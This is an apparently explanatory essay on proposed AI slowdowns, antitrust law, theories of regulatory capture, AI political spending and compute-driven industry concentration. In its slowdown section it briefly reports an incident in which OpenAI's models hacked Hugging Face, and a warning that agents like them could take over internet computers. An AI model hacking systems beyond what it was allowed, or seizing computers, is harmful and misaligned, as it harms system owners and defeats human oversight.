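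Open-weight developers might pass a test for biological risks by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model remained hard to retrain on those threats and was no worse at unrelated tasks. A challenger that sells mainly coding tools would lose little by leaving that knowledge out. But the model had only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it in a prompt.

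## Would an agreed slowdown protect the leading companies?

Under an agreed slowdown, developers would hold one another back, whereas approval rules make them wait for a regulator. Whether the slowdown protected the leading companies would depend on whom it covered.

The main proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face suggested that a more capable but equally badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

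The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Training would continue throughout. Amodei accepted that the agreement among companies would raise legal problems and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

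Within nine hours, Amodei's main American rivals had endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of them committed to a particular limit, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

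### Who would catch up?

Suppose a challenger is four months behind the leaders, about the average lag Mozilla reports for open-weight models, and both normally improve at the same rate. The leaders then work at half speed for a year. The table shows how far behind the challenger is, in months of normal progress.

| Months since the start | Only leaders slow down; challenger does its own research | Only leaders slow down; challenger copies them | Everyone slows down |
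|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 ahead | 2 | 4 |

If the leaders slow to half their normal speed, a challenger that is four months behind and does its own research at the leaders' normal speed catches up in eight months. In general, a challenger with lag L catches up in L/(1 − s) if the leaders work at a fraction s of their normal speed. A challenger that only copies what the leaders released four months earlier narrows the gap but never closes it, though real challengers do some research and some copying.

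If everyone slows down, the ranking stays the same, but the challenger needs eight months instead of four to match the model the leaders were selling at the start. The leaders therefore have twice as long to sell that model without an equivalent competitor.

An agreed slowdown would be worse for challengers if the leaders wrote terms that only they could meet. Suppose nobody could train a more capable model without embedded evaluators, and the few qualified evaluators all worked at the leading companies. A challenger that started four months behind and had to stop completely would be ten months behind after a year, even with the leaders at half speed.

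Amodei's second step could produce a mix of these results because it covers only democratic countries. An American or European challenger that joined would keep its place in the ranking, while Chinese developers could continue at full speed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so by the same formula, Moonshot could catch up in about 128 days if the leaders worked at half speed. Amodei acknowledges that a slowdown greater than the US lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) also calls for keeping US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Controls that slowed Chinese developers enough would also protect the leaders from them.

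So far, Anthropic has slowed down only by its own decision. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. If the release slips by the same amount, the delay will equal about two-thirds of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

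Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Researchers could continue with older models, so the progress lost depends on how much the new one helps. If it made research 20% faster, they would lose about three days of progress in a 14-day wait and 18 in a 90-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

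These voluntary steps give challengers a little time and impose nothing on them. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery.

### What could the leaders do in the meantime?

During an agreed slowdown, the leading companies could keep selling their existing models, as they could during an approval delay. A challenger that relies on investors would have to persuade them to fund months in which it might not be allowed to catch up.

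The leaders could also keep buying compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year. If that continued through a year-long slowdown, the company could serve more customers in the meantime and train much larger models as soon as the limits ended. The slowdown would then have delayed the race and given the richest company an advantage when it resumed.

If an agreement covered only public releases, the leading companies could still use their strongest models internally to write code and do research, then release several improvements at once when the agreement expired. Anthropic's 14-day wait does restrict internal use, but only for research on more capable models. Limits on training and internal research would be fairer to challengers than limits on releases, but much harder for outsiders to verify.

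### Why might an agreement be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se," whatever the reasons for them. These usually include agreements to limit output, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might see a coordinated pause as such an agreement.

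Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a poor defense. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defense, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the risk were catastrophic and fell mainly on people outside the market, but few companies would want to spend years in litigation testing that.

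The legal risk depends on how the slowdown is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a fix. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A binding contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause credible would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that an agreement exists.

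The waiver that Amodei requested might not protect the companies, because a promise by federal agencies not to sue would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy. But a law that slowed everyone equally would preserve the ranking as well as a private agreement would, so making a slowdown legal would not stop it from entrenching the leaders.

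### Exemption or guidance?

Many proposals would not go as far as an antitrust exemption. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

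A bill in Congress deals with sharing safety information, which is an easier problem than a slowdown because warning a rival about a dangerous flaw doesn't limit anyone's output. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF asks the agencies to protect low-risk information sharing in general, starting from their 1996 policy for health care. That policy covered data more than three months old from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. Guidance for AI would need its own rules, because three leading developers could not meet those conditions and a three-month-old warning about a dangerous model would be nearly useless.

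### Is it a cartel?

The strongest language came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian challenger to the leading companies. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), he called the plan a cartel. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies setting the standards and the pace for everyone.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognized three credit-rating firms for use in its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to qualify. It later recognized a few more, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000, and those three went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities. In 1985, European carmakers won an antitrust exemption after arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

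In both precedents, incumbents controlled who could take part in a market. They are less relevant to an agreement that restrains only its members, because companies outside a cartel usually gain when its members hold back. Cohere would probably benefit if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and it did not. Gomez's argument is much stronger against standards that also bind companies with no say in them. The same distinction applies to the critics in an NPR report, Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, who say a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

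Other critics doubt the leaders' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants to make compulsory. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would grant one. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the plan would otherwise look like another attempt at regulatory capture.

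On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Huamani reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development, mainly through public statements on September 12, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

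Three rivals publicly supported Amodei's essay, but this is weak evidence of an agreement because none of them committed to a limit, date or penalty. The evidence would be stronger if the four companies then slowed down in similar ways. An antitrust case would also concern harm to customers, who could be worse off even if challengers gained.

None of the four companies had commented on the suit by the next day. Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin safety work. In August, before the essay, Amodei responded to the broader charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies," Fortune reported. Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with that claim, but it does not show what terms the company would seek in an agreement that also covered competitors.

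### Which terms would make it a safety agreement?

Public supervision is the most important safeguard. If a government body approves the limits, checks compliance and publishes its reasons, companies cannot quietly turn a safety limit into a commercial one. Karpf notes that embedded supervisors work in banking because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

An agreed slowdown should include only restrictions that each reduce a specific danger. A wait before using a new model to develop its successor could qualify, but a ban on cheaper versions of existing models would protect prices without making anyone safer. If the agreement had an end date, the supervisor would have to justify any extension, whereas members of a cartel would want to keep the restrictions for as long as they were profitable.

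Open membership would address the problem in Gomez's credit-rating example. Any developer that met published criteria could join on equal terms and have the same say in the rules. Newcomers would also need access to evaluators, since they couldn't otherwise show that they met the criteria.

The companies should also never discuss prices or customers. Release dates are harder to keep out of their discussions, and a developer that knows when its rivals must wait can plan its own sales around those delays. The supervisor could collect the dates from each company separately and tell it only whether it may proceed.

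Even with all these terms, an agreement that slowed every developer equally would preserve their ranking. It could let challengers catch up by limiting only models more capable than the best ones already on sale. The challenger in the example would then reach the leaders' starting level in four months instead of eight. This would reduce safety because more companies would have models at that level sooner, including companies that publish their models' weights.

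## Who asks for AI rules, and what do they gain?

Many critics of the slowdown plan distrusted it because its author runs one of the companies it would restrain. Economists have a well-known theory of why businesses ask for regulation, which takes its name from American liquor laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but some of their representatives feared that he would succeed.

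Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer.

The two groups do not have to cooperate. Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and bootleggers provide money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that regulation lasts when both groups want it, and that bootleggers care mostly about the details. For example, a bootlegger profits from a ban on Sunday sales but would not profit from a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might prefer.

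Yandle's favorite example from the 1970s is a federal rule that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove pollution, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the rule. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States did too, because it gave power companies less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Yandle sees stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones as a sign that bootleggers have influenced the rules.

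### The theory applied to AI

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the theory to AI in 2026. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety advocates, who play the Baptists, stoke public fear of AI, and that fear creates demand for rules.
2. Leading developers face intense competition, so they have a reason to want protection.
3. Regulators rely on developers' expertise, which lets developers influence details such as which companies a law covers.
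4. Incumbents have already paid the cost of organizing politically, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have nobody to represent them.
5. Sincere advocates make it politically cheap for incumbents to support rules that hurt their rivals.

R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere, but concludes that the resulting rules burden small firms most, as they would if the industry had lobbied for them directly.

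The evidence for public fear is strong. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. R Street also makes a reasonable case that competition is intense, reporting that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80% since 2023. Intense competition gives companies a reason to want protection, but it doesn't show that any of them has asked for it.

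R Street mentions another motive, heading off harsher regulation. A company with that motive would want the mildest rule legislators would accept, and that rule might not burden anyone much.

The leading AI developers are not necessarily the best organized politically, either. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI reported less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, but they suggest that an established technology company trying to catch up in AI can have far more lobbyists than the leaders.

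The largest gap in the argument is that the five premises do not establish the conclusion. Whether a rule burdens small firms most depends on its text, and R Street does not discuss the revenue thresholds in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Do the companies' positions fit?

If the theory explains frontier AI laws, leading developers should back rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Those rules should lack exemptions for small firms, and challengers should oppose them. The table shows the main public positions, with Andreessen Horowitz representing start-up investors. SB 1047 is the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and the last column covers the 2025 push for Congress to override state AI laws.

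| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambivalent; thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Supported | Criticized an early version; welcomed the signed law | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; wanted a federal transparency standard |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Welcomed the signed law but wanted a federal one | Supported |
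| Google | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step | An alliance it co-founded campaigned against it | Supported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical; raised constitutional objections | Opposed | Supported |
| Safety groups | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Supported | Opposed |

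The leading AI developers did not generally back these laws. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and neither endorsed SB 53 before it passed. If the two companies had expected such laws to protect them from competition, they would have had reason to support them.

Anthropic is the only leading developer whose behavior might fit the idea that large companies seek regulation to entrench themselves. SB 53 cost it little, but the law would also be cheap for its main rivals and for a challenger the size of Moonshot, so Anthropic would gain almost nothing from their compliance costs. A more plausible benefit is that the law stops competitors from saving money by abandoning practices that Anthropic intends to keep anyway. This would serve Anthropic's interests without excluding anyone from the market.

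The laws also fail the test on exemptions, since both SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small firms from their main duties. An incumbent might still accept such an exemption to placate small businesses while the law burdened the mid-sized companies closest to catching up. But this would work only if the burden were large enough to slow those companies down, and the estimated burden of these laws is far too small.

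The EU's AI Act was easier on existing models than on new ones, the same pattern Yandle pointed to in rules for plants. Models released before August 2025 got two extra years to comply, so a newcomer's first model had to meet the rules before an incumbent's old one did. The advantage is probably small, because few developers still depend on two-year-old models.

Challengers' opposition is the closest match, though it is mixed. Andreessen Horowitz fought all three bills, but it has also invested in OpenAI, so it does not represent only challengers. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 when his company xAI was a newcomer. Incumbents and other challengers both opposed that bill, so their opposition is weak evidence of which group it would have hurt more.

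The history of the California bills fits Yandle's claim about lasting regulation somewhat better. SB 1047 failed with committed safety advocates but hesitant support from one leading developer, while SB 53 passed with a leading developer's endorsement. However, SB 53 was also much milder, which could explain the different outcomes even if bootleggers played no role.

Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the companies have no need to capture AI regulation because they originated it. That doesn't fit the California bills well, since nonprofits co-sponsored them and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, months after its introduction. The argument fits the 2026 proposals for federal testing better, because several of them came from the leading developers.

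The bootleggers might not be AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It points to other groups with a motive to influence an AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies and the health care industry. A rule that only licensed lawyers may give legal advice would protect lawyers from competition by AI companies of any size.

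### Who defeated the 2025 moratorium?

In June 2025, Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He wanted a federal transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until there was one. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* predicted that Anthropic would face less competition if he succeeded. It quoted the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that some state bills went well beyond transparency and included audits or even criminal penalties.

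Many opponents of the moratorium had nothing to gain from weaker competition in AI. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance of left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a former school counselor, feared it would undo a child-protection law her state had just passed.

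Anthropic's opposition therefore explains little of the Senate's 99–1 vote. The campaign had many supporters with moral motives, some of them religious, and would probably have won without a company that stood to gain commercially. The campaign also shows that public hostility can influence legislation even when voters rank AI low among their concerns, as long as organized groups already care about a specific part of it, such as child safety.

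### Money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 midterm campaign, people at leading AI companies gave money to two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* traces most of the network's money to Andreessen Horowitz's co-founders, who together gave $50 million, and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April. Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' public filings. Some of the rest may be in an affiliated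 nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it gave $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit Public First Action, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections. Amodei personally gave the network another $1 million. The nonprofit opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (KERA News, 2026). By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

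Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Citation Needed attributes $37.3 million of spending to Leading the Future, which implies that the side favoring stricter rules spent at least as much. Meta spent much less on these races, with a total of $1.9 million by late June according to an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

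The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not produce a nominee who opposes regulation.

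Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million primary total on this one contest, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. By late October, only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future also lost the competitive general election race it spent the most on, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

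These sums are hard to explain by the cost of complying with existing laws. Anthropic's $40 million would pay for a compliance team costing $3 million a year for 13 years, and the $8.1 million spent against Bores would pay for one for almost three. Both sides were more likely trying to influence future rules, which could cost much more, and whether states or Congress would write them.

The two sides also agree on more than their advertising suggests. Both networks accept some guardrails and see a need to protect children online, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. It matters more for the entrenchment claim that OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive paid for opposing campaigns. If state safety laws clearly protected the leading developers as a group, the two executives should have been on the same side.

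### What does the industry usually ask for?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined news coverage to see how companies try to influence AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 methods, including lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials. The researchers then looked for these methods in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection shared among researchers. The other 75 were Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

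They found 249 instances. They also recorded the accompanying arguments, which appeared in 49 of the articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to economic competitiveness in 12.

None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is dangerous and needs stricter rules. This suggests that the industry mostly used its influence in that period to push for weaker regulation. If so, too little protection for the public was a greater risk than entrenchment through strict rules.

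The counts are rough. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently, and they initially chose exactly the same methods for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list of capture methods is also very broad, since it includes exaggerating a product's abilities and breaking privacy law.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their sample also ends before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so it could not include the main case of a leading developer asking for a safety law.

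A bill prompted by public anger can still serve the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who act in haste may expose the public to regulatory capture, because companies have more resources than the public and more interest in the details. Companies could use their influence to weaken a rule for everyone or to shape it in favor of the largest firms. Birhane and colleagues' findings suggest that weaker rules were the more likely result, at least up to early 2025.

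### Sacks and Amodei

The argument between David Sacks and Dario Amodei in August 2026 began on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's chief brand officer called this "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, saying rules only Anthropic could easily follow would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors.

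Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley too readily equates regulation with capture and the concentration of power. He thought it was also too simple to believe the opposite, that regulation just restrains companies for the benefit of ordinary people. In his view, the effect depends on the content of the rule, and fair institutions can spread power. He wrote that courts protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, even though they may seem elitist.

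He then defended Anthropic's record, writing that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that the federal testing Anthropic favors would be more rigorous for the most capable models. He added that Anthropic would want any slowdown to restrain the leaders while letting others catch up.

Baker had also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Kahn reports that Amodei instead blamed "a crisis of trust" and said a cheerful marketing campaign could not fix it. Amodei thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

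Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI," referring to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He expected developers to face long waits for testing and approval. He also expected the United States to fall behind China, which he thought would not accept the same constraints. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content.

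### Does Amodei's defense match the bills?

His description of SB 53 is mostly accurate but too strong, because a start-up below the revenue threshold must still meet the law's lighter requirements if it has trained a large enough model.

SB 1047 would have been much harder on start-ups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and had no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could have been subject to all of its requirements. Amodei says Anthropic objected to the lower threshold and was ambivalent about the bill.

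Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal testing is also less lenient than SB 53, because its spending threshold could cover a start-up with no revenue. Such a company is not small, but it could be the kind of challenger that threatens Anthropic. Lighter tests for less capable models would help it only until its models caught up.

SB 53 also does little to slow the leading developers, since it mostly requires what they were already doing. But Sacks's claim that only Anthropic could easily comply is even less accurate. OpenAI and Google can comply just as easily, and even the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements would probably spend less than 1% of its revenue on compliance.

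Sacks has a stronger argument about queues for approval, since delay could hurt challengers much more than paperwork would. Much of his disagreement with Amodei comes from treating different rules as one, because Amodei's best evidence is about disclosure laws and Sacks's best objection is to requiring approval before release.

### A backer's motive does not settle the effect

A self-interested company can support a rule that works. In the early 1990s, the US government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. Yandle uses this as an example of bootleggers, but Weyerhaeuser's profit did not reduce the owls' protection. The Chicago meatpackers likewise praised a law that improved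 the quality of meat.

Sincere campaigners can also entrench incumbents by accident. Yandle notes that consumer groups who want cautious drug approval help the companies whose drugs are already approved. If a safety group persuaded Congress to make every AI developer pass the same expensive tests before each release, some start-ups might be unable to afford them. The group could then help the three leaders more than their own lobbyists have.

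Opponents of regulation form similar coalitions. Some free-market think tanks oppose state AI laws on principle, and some investors oppose them because the laws would bind companies they have invested in. If self-interest discredited a position, it would discredit both Anthropic's support for SB 53 and Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to it, and would not show whether the bill is good.

Motives are still a useful guide to which parts of a bill need careful reading. If Yandle is right that bootleggers care about the details, the amendments a company requests should reveal more than its endorsement. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop SB 1047's proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. Both changes would have eased the bill's burden on Anthropic's rivals as well as on Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have been trying to reduce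 its own regulatory risk, and its requests were close to the opposite of raising rivals' costs.

The same approach would work for federal testing. Anthropic's critics would have better evidence of capture if the company lobbied to restrict testing to evaluators already working with the leading developers, or lobbied against giving challengers the quick appeal that its published framework supports.

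## Does computing cost concentrate the industry more than regulation does?

Few companies could afford the computing power behind a frontier model, even if none of them shaped rules to suit itself. Amodei says AI tends to concentrate economic power because of this cost. If computing cost alone would leave the industry with about three leaders, critics may be blaming regulation for concentration it has barely affected.

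### What does it cost to stay at the frontier?

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. Even so, training a single model is not the largest expense.

Before the final training run, a developer pays for smaller experiments, for data that other models generate, and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with just under 10% going to final training runs. The share was 12% at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. A company that can pay for one large training run may therefore have only a fraction of the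 money it needs for the research that comes first.

Serving customers takes even more compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic also rents compute from a competitor, SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the payments at $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029.

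Investors have covered much of the cost. OpenAI raised $122 billion in venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic raised another $65 billion. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion, which would pay for about ten weeks of Anthropic's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised 42% of the $560.4 billion that KPMG counts worldwide for the half-year.

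Lenders have also provided large sums. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data center plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. A company can evidently borrow far more than its annual revenue if lenders believe in its models, but a newcomer without a successful model would find that much harder.

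### How does that compare with compliance?

In the entry model, the number of firms plus one (n + 1) is proportional to the square root of market size divided by fixed cost. If a leader spends half of its $40 billion a year on research and development and the rest on serving customers, its fixed cost is $20 billion. Complying with the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, at the earlier estimate of $3.8 million a year, would raise that fixed cost by 0.02% and lower n + 1 by 0.01%. For a challenger with fixed costs of $1 billion, compliance would raise fixed costs by 0.4% and lower n + 1 by 0.2%.

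Rising compute costs concentrate the industry much more than regulation does. Let n be the number of firms the market has room for. If every developer's fixed costs quadrupled in a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has been doing, and the market did not grow, n + 1 would halve, so a market with room for seven firms would have room for only three.

But the market has been growing even faster. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue more than tripled between January and August 2026, while their compute spending takes a year to triple or quadruple. If revenue fairly measures market size, then under the model the industry had room for more firms in August than in January. However, the same two companies earned nearly all of the extra revenue, so a newcomer could not count on a share of it.

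### Which came first, the laws or the concentration?

The industry was already concentrated before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Google was next with 7%.

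Some challengers had also given up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think these start-ups realized that a market of a given size could support fewer developers as the cost of a frontier model rose. None of the three start-ups had to comply with a frontier safety law at the time.

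This timing shows that the industry can concentrate without regulation, though regulation may still add to the concentration. Companies sometimes react to a law before it applies, and European negotiators had agreed on the outline of the AI Act by December 2023. But a company that could not pay for its next model seems unlikely to have been sold because of a distant duty to write documentation.

There is no sign so far that the laws have stopped the set of competitors from changing. Epoch AI dates the first model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection is an extrapolation that counts models, so it is weak evidence of how many companies will be able to compete.

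### The case for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two firms' shares of the total output Q. Railways were the classic example, because a second track costs about as much to lay as the first and the two have to share the traffic.

Korinek and Vipra see strong forces pushing the AI industry toward concentration. A frontier model is expensive to create and cheap to run, so the cost per user falls as the number of users rises. The same model can write code, plan a holiday and give health advice, which lets its developer spread the cost over many industries. The best researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

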